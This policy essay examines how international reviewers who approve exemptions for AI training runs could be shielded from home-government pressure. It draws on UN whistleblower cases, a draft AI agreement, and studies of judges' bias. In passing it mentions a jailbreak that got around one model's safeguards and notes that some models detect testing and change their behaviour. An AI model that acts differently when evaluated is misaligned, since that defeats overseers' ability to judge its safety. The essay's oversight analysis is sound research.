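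A duty to report approaches would also help, because Weller could tell the ministry that she had no choice but to report them. The UN's rules include part of such a duty. The consultation rule in the Standards of Conduct covers only host governments, but staff must also report possible fraudulent acts, which appear to include corruption. The United Nations (2016) defines corruption to include seeking to influence the misuse of official authority for an undue benefit. Offering Weller a well-paid post in return for her vote fits that definition. The ministry is more likely to just tell her how much the country needs the drug model, which the definition probably does not cover.

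### Emma Reilly's complaint

The best-documented recent case concerns a favour to a government rather than a threat. Emma Reilly, an Irish lawyer, worked in Geneva for the UN's human rights office, which provides the secretariat of the Human Rights Council. In February 2013 she objected to how the office handled requests from China's delegation. Before a Council session, the delegation would ask whether particular activists would attend, and by her account the office confirmed their names.

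Reilly believed that this put the activists and their families in danger, because the authorities could threaten relatives before anyone had spoken. According to an opinion article in The Quint that took her side, her branch chief told staff to share the names so as "not to exacerbate the Chinese mistrust against us". She testified that he avoided her when she raised the matter, and that his superior told her to trust his political judgement. She also took the matter to the internal investigators in 2013 and 2015, to successive heads and deputy heads of the human rights office, and in 2018 to the Secretary-General, but she said nobody acted on it.

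A UN liaison officer took a different view of the practice in a 2016 email, writing that attendance at Council sessions was usually public, though she knew of no country besides China that asked about particular people, the South China Morning Post reported. An activist who testified for Reilly countered that he made his participation public only after a session, so that nobody could use the information against his family beforehand. In 2012 the authorities had tried to stop him from attending by pressuring his brother, and in 2019 they confined the brother to his city from February to June. The UN's lawyers did not seriously challenge this evidence.

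### Eight years of requests and reviews

Reilly asked the Ethics Office for protection in July 2016. The office found no prima facie case, and a later review agreed. She had one success in May 2019, when the Dispute Tribunal, the UN's staff court of first instance, held that the UN had unlawfully failed to act on a complaint she had made.

That September she filed a different complaint, accusing a former deputy head of the human rights office of misrepresenting her academic credentials. The office transferred Reilly in October, and she asked for protection again. The Ethics Office accepted that the policy protected her complaint but saw no link between it and the transfer.

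In July 2020 an outside reviewer, who ran the ethics office of the UN's refugee agency, reversed that decision and found a prima facie case. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Open Letter to UN Secretary General* quotes him as writing, "Retaliation has been constant since 2013". He recommended giving her a suitable post, and opening an investigation if the human rights office would not accept his finding.

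The UN's head of management refused to accept the report. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) lists her reasons: the reviewer had revisited matters that other bodies had already settled, had not asked management for its comments, and had proposed remedies before anyone had established retaliation. The Ethics Office still sent the case to the investigators, but in January 2021 they declined to investigate because they saw no valid prima facie case.

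The Dispute Tribunal found that the policy gave the head of management no authority to reject the reviewer's report, but let her decision stand because it was reasonable. The Appeals Tribunal upheld that result in 2025, holding that management had an implied power to decline to act on a report that exceeded its limits (United Nations, *2025-UNAT-1559, Emma Reilly*, 2025).

The objections to the report had substance, since a reviewer should hear both sides. But a second, properly conducted review could have fixed that. Instead, management set aside a finding against itself, and the investigators then treated the finding as void. An AI body should not copy this part of the UN's system. If Weller won such a finding, the Director-General could reject it while depending on her government for a second term.

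### The dismissal

In June 2020 the UN told Reilly in writing that she was not authorised to discuss her complaints with member states or the media. A senior official repeated this eight days later. Reilly thought the instruction was illegal and carried on. She posted or reposted more than 300 messages on Twitter, gave at least ten interviews, and wrote to American, Irish, Austrian, Swiss and EU representatives, among others.

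The UN dismissed her in a letter dated 9 November 2021, ending a nine-year career, according to The Irish Times' *China, the UN Human Rights Office and the Irish whistleblower*. It paid her in lieu of notice and gave her half the usual termination indemnity. The UN argued that she had defied instructions and run a public campaign to vilify the organisation, and that this was different from reporting misconduct.

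When the Dispute Tribunal ruled on the dismissal in November 2023, it divided her conduct in two. The policy protects someone who reports misconduct to an outsider if three conditions hold:

- The report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
- The internal route is not possible, because the person has grounds to fear retaliation from whoever should receive the report, because evidence would probably disappear, or because the UN has left an earlier report without a written reply for six months.
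- The person takes no payment or other benefit for it.

Reilly's letters to governments and the EU met all three. The tribunal accepted that she had seen a danger to activists and their families, and that the UN had never answered her reports about the practice. The terms of reference for the panel that looked into her complaints in 2019 and 2020 excluded the sharing of names. The UN could not take away this protection simply by ordering her to stop.

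The tribunal did not, however, regard her interviews and posts as reporting. In them she had accused officials of complicity in genocide and urged donors to withhold money. The tribunal called her conduct serious misconduct and upheld the dismissal. One of the protected letters had also raised the idea of withholding money, so who she was addressing seems to have mattered as much as what she said.

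None of these rulings decided whether the UN was wrong to confirm names to China. Reilly had the stronger argument about her letters, and the UN's long failure to investigate her original concern is hard to defend. But her public accusations were so serious that any employer would have found them difficult to tolerate. The judgment shows that a reviewer can be right that the internal channel failed and still lose her job over how she responds.

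The rule on outside reports would also be awkward for Weller, because it protected letters to foreign governments but not interviews. If her own ministry is pressing her, the government most eager to hear about it is the rival state's, and writing to that government could look like treason at home. The usual six-month wait for a reply would outlast many decisions on training runs, although she could report outside sooner if she had grounds to fear retaliation from the Director-General.

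The official would also have trouble proving their case, since the organisation holds most of the documents. In another dismissal case, the Secretary-General expressly refused to obey the Dispute Tribunal's order to produce documents. The Appeals Tribunal found this "troubling" but still ruled against the former staff member (United Nations, *2025-UNAT-1567*, 2025).

### The whistleblower article in the MIRI agreement

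The MIRI draft goes much further than the UN policy because it was written with hostile governments in mind. As Scher and colleagues point out, nothing in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty or the IAEA's inspection system protects an informant whose own government retaliates, unless that country's law does. Article X of their draft is meant to protect such informants.

It protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation of the agreement, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Employees, contractors, public officials and researchers all qualify. So do family members and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the report. Weller's parents and brother would therefore have a protection that the General Convention does not give them.

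Member states must prohibit and prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, criminal charges, imprisonment, restrictions on movement and "other adverse measures", which would surely cover a withdrawn security clearance. Secrecy clauses in contracts are void where they would block a protected report. The technical body must run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Member states must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and arrange safe transit.

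All this depends on whether the article covers Weller's report. Scher and colleagues wrote the article for people who know about hidden chips, secret training runs and prohibited research. Their examples do not include pressure on the officials who judge applications.

If her ministry asks her to overlook a false declaration in the drug model's file, she can report an attempted violation, and the article covers her. If the application is honest and the ministry just wants her vote, she has no false declaration to report, so the article covers her only if the agreement forbids the pressure itself. Her protection is weakest when the ministry wants her to block the rival's run. A refused application leaves a model untrained, so she could hardly argue that the request created a risk of extinction.

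Even if the article covers Weller, it could expose her. Another paragraph of Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the compliance information it receives, and says the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If Weller is American or Chinese, a report against her own government might go straight to that government. That would conflict with the promise to protect her identity, and the article does not state which rule prevails. Removing her name from the report would do little to hide her identity if she is the only board member from her country.

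### A clause that would cover reviewers

A few added sentences would settle most of this:

> No Party may seek to influence a reviewer's decision except by arguments made openly to the board. An attempt violates this Agreement whether or not it succeeds. A reviewer who reports an attempt in good faith is a Covered Whistleblower, even if her own account is the only evidence. "Reviewer" includes part-time experts and seconded officials. The technical body shall withhold the report from the government concerned until the reviewer and her relatives have had the chance to reach safety.

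The first two sentences make pressure itself a violation, so it no longer matters whether the ministry wants a yes or a no, or whether the application is sound. The third is necessary because Article X requires "credible" information, and Weller may have only her memory of a phone call. The body can still decide not to believe her. The last sentence delays disclosure rather than forbidding it because the accused government must eventually hear the allegation and answer it.

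Suppose Weller reports the call about the drug model on the day she receives it. A month later, her government withdraws her clearance and the state university ends her husband's contract. With the added clause, her report clearly qualifies for protection, and both acts would be violations if they were a response to it. She would still have to persuade someone that they were. The UN's rule on the burden of proof is worth borrowing because it would require her government to show that it would have done the same without the report.

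Enforcement is weaker. The Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the agreement, and the article on disputes does not exclude the accused state from that decision. The Council can then order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the forceful measures the draft calls "protective actions". It would be unlikely to do any of this over one cancelled clearance, and none of it would give her husband his job back. Compensation from the technical body would be a more realistic remedy.

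Asylum doesn't depend on an official's own government, at least once she is abroad. States have admitted experts under special programs before, as when a 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Scher and colleagues think refugee law may need a supplement, because it requires a well-founded fear of persecution and AI whistleblowers might not meet that requirement. Weller's parents would still have to get past their own country's border police.

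A third country should offer asylum to an official who reports pressure from her government. If the rival state took her in, her government would call every later vote she cast the work of a defector. The agreement should also state that she keeps her seat on the board and her access to its files. Otherwise the body could sideline her, as the UN sidelined Yakimetz, and a government that wanted her gone would benefit.

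## Do sworn and protected officials decide independently of their home state?

Dumitru Mazilu, Vladimir Yakimetz and José Bustani are known because their conflicts with governments became public, so their cases cannot show how often sworn and protected officials favour their home state without visible conflict. Several researchers have tried to measure such favouritism by counting decisions. Most have studied international judges, who promise to be impartial and often hear cases involving their own state.

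Most of these studies find that officials' nationality affects their decisions, but they are less clear about why. An oath can address some of the possible causes better than others.

### Separating a leaning from the merits

A judge may vote for her own state because it has the better case. Researchers can allow for this by comparing her vote with those of her colleagues, who have seen the same evidence.

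Suppose Joan Weller's board has decided ten applications from her country and twenty from elsewhere, with these results:

| | Approvals by Weller | Approvals by her six colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten applications from her country | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 60 votes (60%) |
| Twenty applications from elsewhere | 14 of 20 (70%) | 72 of 120 votes (60%) |

Weller approved 90% of the ten applications from her home country, while her colleagues cast 60% of their votes for the same ten. Since they all judged the same files, the quality of the applications does not explain the 30-point gap. Some of the gap may exist because Weller is more lenient with everybody, as she was 10 points more lenient than her colleagues on the other twenty applications. Subtracting those 10 points leaves an estimate that she favours her own country by 20 points.

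A difference of twenty percentage points over ten applications is only two votes. If Weller had no home leaning and a 70% chance of approving each application, she would still approve nine or more of the ten about 15% of the time. Researchers address this by pooling the votes of many judges over many years, but they learn about the group this way and little about any one judge. A board that decided a dozen applications a year could hardly prove that a particular reviewer was biased before her three-year term ended.

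The method also relies on the colleagues being a fair comparison. The estimate will be too high if they come from rival states and are biased against Weller's country, and too low if she persuades them in the meeting, because her influence raises their approvals as well.

A judge might also side with her own state more often because she understands the case better than her colleagues do. *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, a 2022 review of the research on international judges by Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues, points out that at the European Court of Human Rights the judge from the accused state often helps colleagues understand its law. This matters most when the documents are in a language the others cannot read.

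### What the counts found

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) is a statistical study of how the court's judges voted in cases between states. It found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them, and it also found that they favour states about as wealthy as their own. A ministry is unlikely to order a judge to help countries of similar income, so the second result suggests that shared outlook explains some of the votes.

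A few dozen cases is a small sample, and a judge's own state is a party to only some of them. A state can also appoint an ad hoc judge for a single case, and Larsson and colleagues report that these judges strongly tend to favour the state that chose them. Their position differs from that of a reviewer with a fixed term, because one side picked them for one dispute.

The European Court of Human Rights supplies much more data, because every panel includes a judge from the accused state. Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, analysed its judges' dissents and found that judges were less likely to find a violation by the state that had nominated them. Otherwise they did not vote according to that state's interests, and Voeten found no systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. He also found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments more.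 However, such data reveal differences between judges only when decisions are split, and cannot reveal a bias shared by every judge on a panel.

The WTO's Appellate Body assigned its members to cases at random, which allows a cleaner test of home-state bias. Disputes heard by a member from one of the states involved should otherwise resemble the rest. Eric Arias used this to show that members were biased towards their home state, and Larsson and colleagues consider it reasonable to call the effect causal. But the result comes mainly from cases involving the United States, so it may not hold for other countries.

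Like judges, members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, promise to be independent, and the EU's treaties forbid them to take instructions from governments. The commissioner for agriculture alone is responsible for the fund that makes up the largest share of the EU budget. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, compared countries' shares of the budget with the nationality of that commissioner. Providing the commissioner raised a country's share of the whole budget by one percentage point on average, worth 850 million euros a year. Before their nationals took the post, these countries' shares had not followed a different trend from other countries' shares, which makes it less likely that they would have received the extra money anyway.

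Gehring and Schneider's result suggests that giving one person sole charge of a valuable decision is risky. It does not show why farmers in the commissioner's home country benefited. The commissioner may have favoured them deliberately, understood their problems best, or merely been easier for the home ministry to reach.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors, whose work is closer to Weller's. These inspectors do not cast individual votes that an outsider could count, and their findings are often confidential.

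### Pressure, incentive, bias and selection

At least four different causes could produce the same vote for the home state.

| Cause | How it might affect Weller | What her oath can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | The ministry telephones and she gives in | It forbids her to comply and gives her a reason to refuse |
| Incentive | Nobody telephones, but she wants a second term | It forbids her to vote for that reason, but only she knows her motive |
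| Bias | She trusts the home laboratory because she knows it well | It helps only if she notices the bias |
| Selection | Her government nominated her because she already favoured such projects | Very little, since she votes as she honestly thinks right |

None of these studies measures pressure directly, since a coerced vote looks the same as a sincere one.

There is better evidence that governments influence international courts through the judges they select, which can make later pressure unnecessary. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten found that judges on the European Court of Human Rights differ mainly in how far they are willing to extend the court's reach. Neither legal culture nor the human rights records of the judges' countries explained these differences, but governments' politics did influence which kind of judge they appointed. Larsson and colleagues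 add that some governments that thought the court too activist have started appointing more restrained judges.

Bias can also arise from the appointment itself. Foreign investors who sue a state often do so before private arbitrators, some of whom the two sides appoint. By one count that Larsson and colleagues quote, these appointees wrote 94% of the dissents and never dissented against the side that named them. Selection alone could explain this, since each side looks for a sympathetic arbitrator. But Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev ran a survey experiment to isolate the effect of appointment, and found that arbitrators favour whoever appointed them, beyond any effect of selection.

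If that applies to Weller, her government's nomination could make her more favourable to its applications even if it had chosen her at random. The comparison is imperfect, because an arbitrator serves for one case and may want the same client to hire them again, whereas Weller is paid a salary for three years whatever she decides.

### What happened when judges could no longer be reappointed

When the European Court of Human Rights switched to single terms in 2010, the change applied immediately to sitting judges. Researchers could therefore compare the same judges before and after they lost the chance of reappointment, with their upbringing, training and original selection unchanged.

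Stiansen's *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* reports that sitting judges became significantly less likely to side with the state that had nominated them after the reform. It had been unclear whether the reform would affect judges with high reputations and settled views. The result is good evidence that career incentives caused at least part of the judges' tendency to favour their home states, and that states can reduce this tendency by changing judges' terms of appointment.

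The evidence is imperfect. The judges were also gaining experience, and the reform lengthened their terms as well, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The reform reduced the leaning but may not have ended it.

Judges' written arguments changed too. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) examines the separate opinions that judges of the same court add to its judgments. Under non-renewable terms, judges wrote more of these opinions, and more of the opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge while fewer defended it. Judges also became more likely to treat a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their own state on how to fix it. Separate opinions are voluntary, so their number partly reflects which judges like to write. But a judge worried about renomination would probably not volunteer public criticism of her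 government.

Judges on the EU's Court of Justice can still be reappointed, but *Shaping the Bench*, a study of every potential reappointment there, concludes that renewable terms need not weaken independence. It finds that governments consider both a judge's ideology and her likely influence on the law. The court keeps its judges' votes secret to protect them, but governments still drop judges for their ideology. Reappointment is nevertheless common, because governments value an influential judge. Where judges choose who among them fills the court's leading positions, governments tend to keep those whom their colleagues rate highly.

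That conclusion seems too hopeful for an AI board. The study shows how governments choose whom to keep, but a high reappointment rate could mean that judges are careful not to offend them. If governments sometimes drop judges over ideology, even rarely, the others have reason to worry. A government might also find an obedient reviewer more useful than an influential one, since it may want a single approval more than a say in how the rules develop.

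Renewable terms are still the norm. Larsson and colleagues found that 16 of 24 international courts expressly allow judges to be reappointed, and that the average term is six years. They doubt that limiting judges to a single term ends their career worries, because the home state's support is often crucial for getting another prestigious post. Stiansen similarly argues that governments can reward loyal judges with other offices.

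### When one biased vote decides

Defenders of international courts can reply that one judge seldom decides a case. If fourteen judges vote on the merits, a fifteenth who always supports her own state will usually not change the outcome.

The strength of this reply depends on the size of the bench and how closely it divides. A biased vote decides a simple majority only when the other members are tied. The table gives the chance of a tie if the others vote independently of one another.

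| Size of the bench | Others find the case evenly balanced (50% chance each of voting yes) | Others mostly agree (80% chance each of voting yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 7 | 31% | 8% |
| 15 | 21% | 1% |

On Weller's board of seven, a biased vote would decide the outcome in about one in twelve clear cases and nearly one in three difficult ones. Her government can also wait to press her until it learns that her colleagues are split three to three, as they are on the drug-discovery model. Her vote is then certain to decide the outcome.

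The reply also assumes that the other members' biases point in different directions. This seems doubtful on the International Court of Justice. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre 2025) used votes in split decisions up to January 2023 to place the judges on a scale, with those who often disagreed far apart. The judges divided along much the same lines as their home states do in the UN General Assembly. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on the court's votes from 1946 to 2015, found that judges vote closely with those from their home states' regional and military allies, although earlier research had found no such effect. Neither pattern proves that governments gave instructions, since selection or a shared outlook could also produce these results. But on a board of seven, four reviewers from allied states who lean the same way can decide a case even if no government has instructed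 them.

Voeten found no geopolitical bias at the European Court of Human Rights, but this may be because its members are all European and it mostly hears complaints by individuals. Requests to exempt American or Chinese training runs would be much more like disputes between states.

A biased member can also influence a case before anyone votes. At the EU's Court of Justice, one judge, the rapporteur, prepares each case for the others. The court normally avoids giving this task to a judge from the state where the case began, although that judge still takes part in the decision. If Weller wrote the technical assessment of her home state's application, her six impartial colleagues might all approve it because she had left out its main fault. Her own vote would not stand out, because it would match theirs.

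### How far the findings apply to technical reviewers

Larsson and colleagues explain that judges' backgrounds matter because legal questions often have several plausible answers. The research on courts is therefore a better guide to how Weller would judge the safety of a drug-discovery model than to how she would count its FLOP.

The evidence on reappointment probably applies best to Weller, because she also depends on her government for a second nomination. If reputable judges responded to that incentive, a mid-career reviewer might respond more strongly. The size of the effect does not apply, because a gain of one percentage point in a country's share of the EU budget is no basis for estimating how many unsafe training runs a board would approve.

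An AI body could gather its own evidence by assigning applications to reviewers at random and saving the first assessment each reviewer writes, before any discussion. It could then compare assessments of home and foreign applications, as in the example above. It would have to keep these first assessments secret from governments.

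## What is different about reviewing a strategically valuable AI training run?

The officials in the historical record were mostly translators, judges, diplomats and human rights experts. Unlike Joan Weller, none of them decided whether a state could build a technology it badly wanted. The argument that protections which only partly worked for them would therefore fail for her depends on four claims: that governments value frontier AI more than earlier subjects of international review, that too few people are qualified to judge it, that the files contain secrets a reviewer may not share, and that nobody can measure whether a training run is safe.

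### How governments treated frontier AI in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed the technique and thought other public models could do the same things without it.

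The government used its power to control exports and needed nobody else's consent. The Commerce Department revoked the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures. Tucker and colleagues describe both the order and its reversal as discretionary executive acts that followed no statutory process. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in return for the reversal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the option of restoring the restrictions. On the day it lifted them, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

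Some of this may have stemmed from the government's dispute with one company, Anthropic. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a disagreement over military contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the same administration, could not tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery". But OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June at the government's request.

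China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. Most Chinese AI technology could still be exported freely, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one of its reasons was to prevent misuse. The strictest part of the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). An application to a review body has to include training code and data. If giving these to foreign reviewers counted as an export, China would have to change its rules before it could submit some applications.

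In December, reporters wrote that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked AI laboratories to pause research that might help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies had told the government they were making faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the New York Times report, says the agency also wanted to limit any further research to a small team that coordinated with it.

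The NSA disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) did not mention a pause, but it confirmed that the companies had reported the weaknesses they found and had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". The request for a pause is therefore disputed, but the government's influence over what the public learned is not.

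These events are evidence that both governments see frontier AI as a strategic asset, and that the American government can act on this within hours. None of them concerned permission for a training run or involved a government pressuring an independent reviewer. In the June order, a government restrained a company from its own country. Weller's ministry might one day want her to refuse a domestic run, or to leave an awkward finding out of her assessment.

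A moratorium could raise or lower these stakes. Governments that joined because they feared superintelligence might care less about winning a race to build it. But if nobody else may train a large model, an exempted run is worth more than it would be today, because the country that gets it has few competitors. Weller's drug-discovery model, at twenty times the ceiling, might be the largest new model in the world that year. For a model with obvious military or commercial uses, the second effect seems likely to be stronger.

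### Few candidates, and most of them dependent

Several American states have begun to regulate outside organisations that check AI systems, and these organisations already struggle to find independent staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and their contractors. Evaluators and company employees often know one another socially and think about AI risks in similar ways.

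The companies also largely control what outsiders may test and publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside the companies, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

A government can also pressure a reviewer through their ties to a company. After June, Anthropic had to keep its promises to the Commerce Department or risk losing access to its foreign customers again. If a government department hinted to a company in that position that a former employee on the review board was being difficult, the company might find it hard to ignore. Weller could then hear about it from an old colleague, without any official calling her.

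Kalkar and colleagues support a rule barring evaluators from judging a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares. But AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, so the rule would exclude many of the people who know the most, at least until they sold their shares.

Reviewers could come from government institutes instead, but these depend on politicians. British ministers created the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, without legislation. According to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), its mandate then shifted twice in fifteen months, from AI safety in general towards national security, and in February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. Rost calls these changes political rather than technical, but describes no case of a minister altering a test result. This is therefore evidence that politicians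 control which questions the institute asks, but not that they control its answers. An expert who hopes to return to such an institute would still know which questions its ministers prefer.

VandeHei says the NSA is the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models thoroughly. A government looking for a candidate might well choose someone from an intelligence agency, with a security clearance and long-standing duties of secrecy.

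Chinese experts face travel restrictions. In 2026 the authorities reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from going abroad for fear that Western companies would recruit them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). New rules also allow exit bans on people whose suspected breaches of export or technology-trade rules may threaten "industrial or technological security". The new rules took effect on 15 September, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

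China's leading AI researchers, start-up founders and managers need permission from Beijing even for short private trips abroad, and so now do their spouses and children, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, a report in the Slovenian magazine *Monitor*. China introduced these limits to keep knowledge at home, and nothing suggests that it had international reviewers in mind, but they would work just as well to stop a reviewer from travelling. Romania kept Dumitru Mazilu away from Geneva by refusing him a travel permit. A Chinese reviewer would need similar permission to attend her first meeting, and her husband would need it to join her.

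International organisations have faced shortages of qualified staff before. In the Chinese reporters' case, the UN's tribunal found no evidence that China had threatened to close the course that trained the reporters. An AI review body would find it harder to dismiss such a threat from a government that already controls its own AI experts' travel.

### When a reviewer knows a secret

People who assess AI already rely on evidence they cannot show. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers have METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

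In that case a company wanted the secrecy, and the evaluators had seen the evidence. A government could go further and stop reviewers from showing evidence to one another. American export law already has a category for this kind of sharing, the deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the letter ending the June restrictions lifted the licence requirement for any "deemed export or deemed reexport" of the two models.

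A similar order addressed to reviewers could make it an offence for an American to show a Canadian colleague the model they were both judging. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the June order, as worded, shut out its British staff and all other foreigners. The order also took effect at once, so one like it could make it an offence for a board to open a file it had lawfully discussed earlier that day.

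Suppose Weller reads the training code for the drug-discovery model and recognises a method from a classified project at her old laboratory, where it made an earlier model unexpectedly good at designing poisons. None of her six colleagues knows this, and the application does not mention it. Her oath requires her to consider only the interests of the review body, which needs to know. But under her country's secrecy law, she could go to prison for telling her colleagues, most of whom are foreigners. If she obeys the law and says nothing, the board may well approve the run without the ministry having to call her.

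If she told the board, she would have a good argument for functional immunity, because she would be speaking at a board meeting about an application she had to decide, and those look like official words. If the Director-General certified that they were, she could rely on the presumption of immunity from the Cumaraswamy case.

The prosecutor would answer that she had promised secrecy years earlier as a government employee, and that a reviewer's job does not include revealing what she learned in an earlier job. None of the immunity cases since 1945 described above, including Cumaraswamy, settled a conflict like this. The better reading seems to be that she is immune, because a reviewer who may not use what she knows cannot do the work. But a national court would be under strong pressure to disagree.

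Her position depends on where the secret came from and whom she tells.

| What Weller does | Would functional immunity cover it? | What her government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the contents of an application with the colleagues who must decide it | Almost certainly, because this is her job | Withdraw her clearance, so that she cannot read later files |
| Tells the same colleagues a secret from her old job | Probably, though her government could argue that the earlier duty of secrecy still applied | Charge her and make her argue immunity in court; withdraw her clearance |
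| Tells a newspaper or a foreign government the same secret | Probably not, unless the review body had authorised it | Prosecute her |
| Refuses to tell her security service what is in the rival's application | Probably, if a refusal counts as an official act | Withdraw her clearance, or press her family |

Weller could also vote against the drug model without giving her reason. Her colleagues are split three to three, so her vote would be enough to stop it. But the company would get a refusal with no explanation, and her colleagues could not check whether her memory was right or whether the method had changed since. Her government knows where she used to work and might guess the reason anyway.

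### Measuring a run and judging its safety

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure the isotopes in a sample and detect traces of material that should not be there. As Rost points out, they do not need to match the abilities of what they inspect. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

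If testers ask a model for help with a forbidden task 300 times and it never helps, they can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that it would help less than 1% of the time. But a rate just under 1% could still mean that it helps almost 10,000 times in a million requests. The estimate also holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Careful reviewers might disagree about whether 300 attempts are enough or 3,000 are needed. If a ministry persuaded its reviewer to switch from one standard to the other, the file would not show it.

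Weller has even less to go on, because she must decide before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments often learn what an AI system can do only after its training or even its release, so they use the amount of computation as a rough measure of danger. To exempt a run above the limit, someone has to set that measure aside and predict that the run will be safe.

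Suppose her board approves a run if the chance of serious misuse is below 5%, and honest experts' estimates for the drug model range from 2% to 10%. Weller privately thinks the figure is 6%. Under pressure she reports 4%, which changes her vote, and her colleagues have no reason to suspect her because some of them honestly believe the same. To hide the model's size instead, she would have to report a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as one below 10^24, an error of more than twentyfold that any colleague who had read the training code could find.

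A reviewer might give in to pressure without knowing it. If she knows what her ministry hopes for, she may find the reassuring tests more interesting. Kalkar and colleagues note that forensic science had to build safeguards against unconscious bias.

Belfield argues that AI is tangible enough for international inspection. A trained model is software, but training it takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor the process much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of good under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

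These are good arguments about finding secret training runs, but they help less with Weller's decision, because nobody disputes that the drug model exists or how large it would be. Belfield was also writing about runs that would soon cost billions of dollars, while the MIRI draft requires approval even for runs that could finish in about a week on sixteen chips, which fit in two servers and don't need a power station.

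### How different is this from nuclear and chemical inspection?

High stakes alone do not make international inspection impossible. Governments cared intensely about weapons inspection too. The United States pushed José Bustani out of the chemical weapons inspectorate while he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, and North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003. Yet the IAEA kept working, and Belfield writes that most assessments find it remarkably successful at promoting nuclear energy, building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Rost also rates the IAEA's accountability as strong, though the consequences can be slow. Its governing board declared Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations.

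| | Nuclear inspection | Chemical inspection | Exemptions for AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do inspectors or reviewers examine? | Nuclear material, equipment and environmental samples | Plants, stockpiles and chemical samples | Training code, data and planned FLOP; sometimes a partly trained model |
| Can a second person repeat the check? | Usually, by measuring again | Usually, by testing another sample | Yes for the FLOP, only partly for safety |
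| Who decides? | A board of governments, on the inspectors' reports | Councils of governments, on the inspectors' reports | On Weller's board, the reviewers themselves |
| Whose activities do they examine? | Mainly those of states without nuclear weapons | Those of all member states | Those of all member states, including the leading AI powers |

Weller's power to decide may matter more than the value of the technology. A state that corrupted one nuclear inspector would still face the other inspectors' measurements and then a vote by governments, but a state that won over Weller when her colleagues were tied would get its exemption at once, unless another body could veto it.

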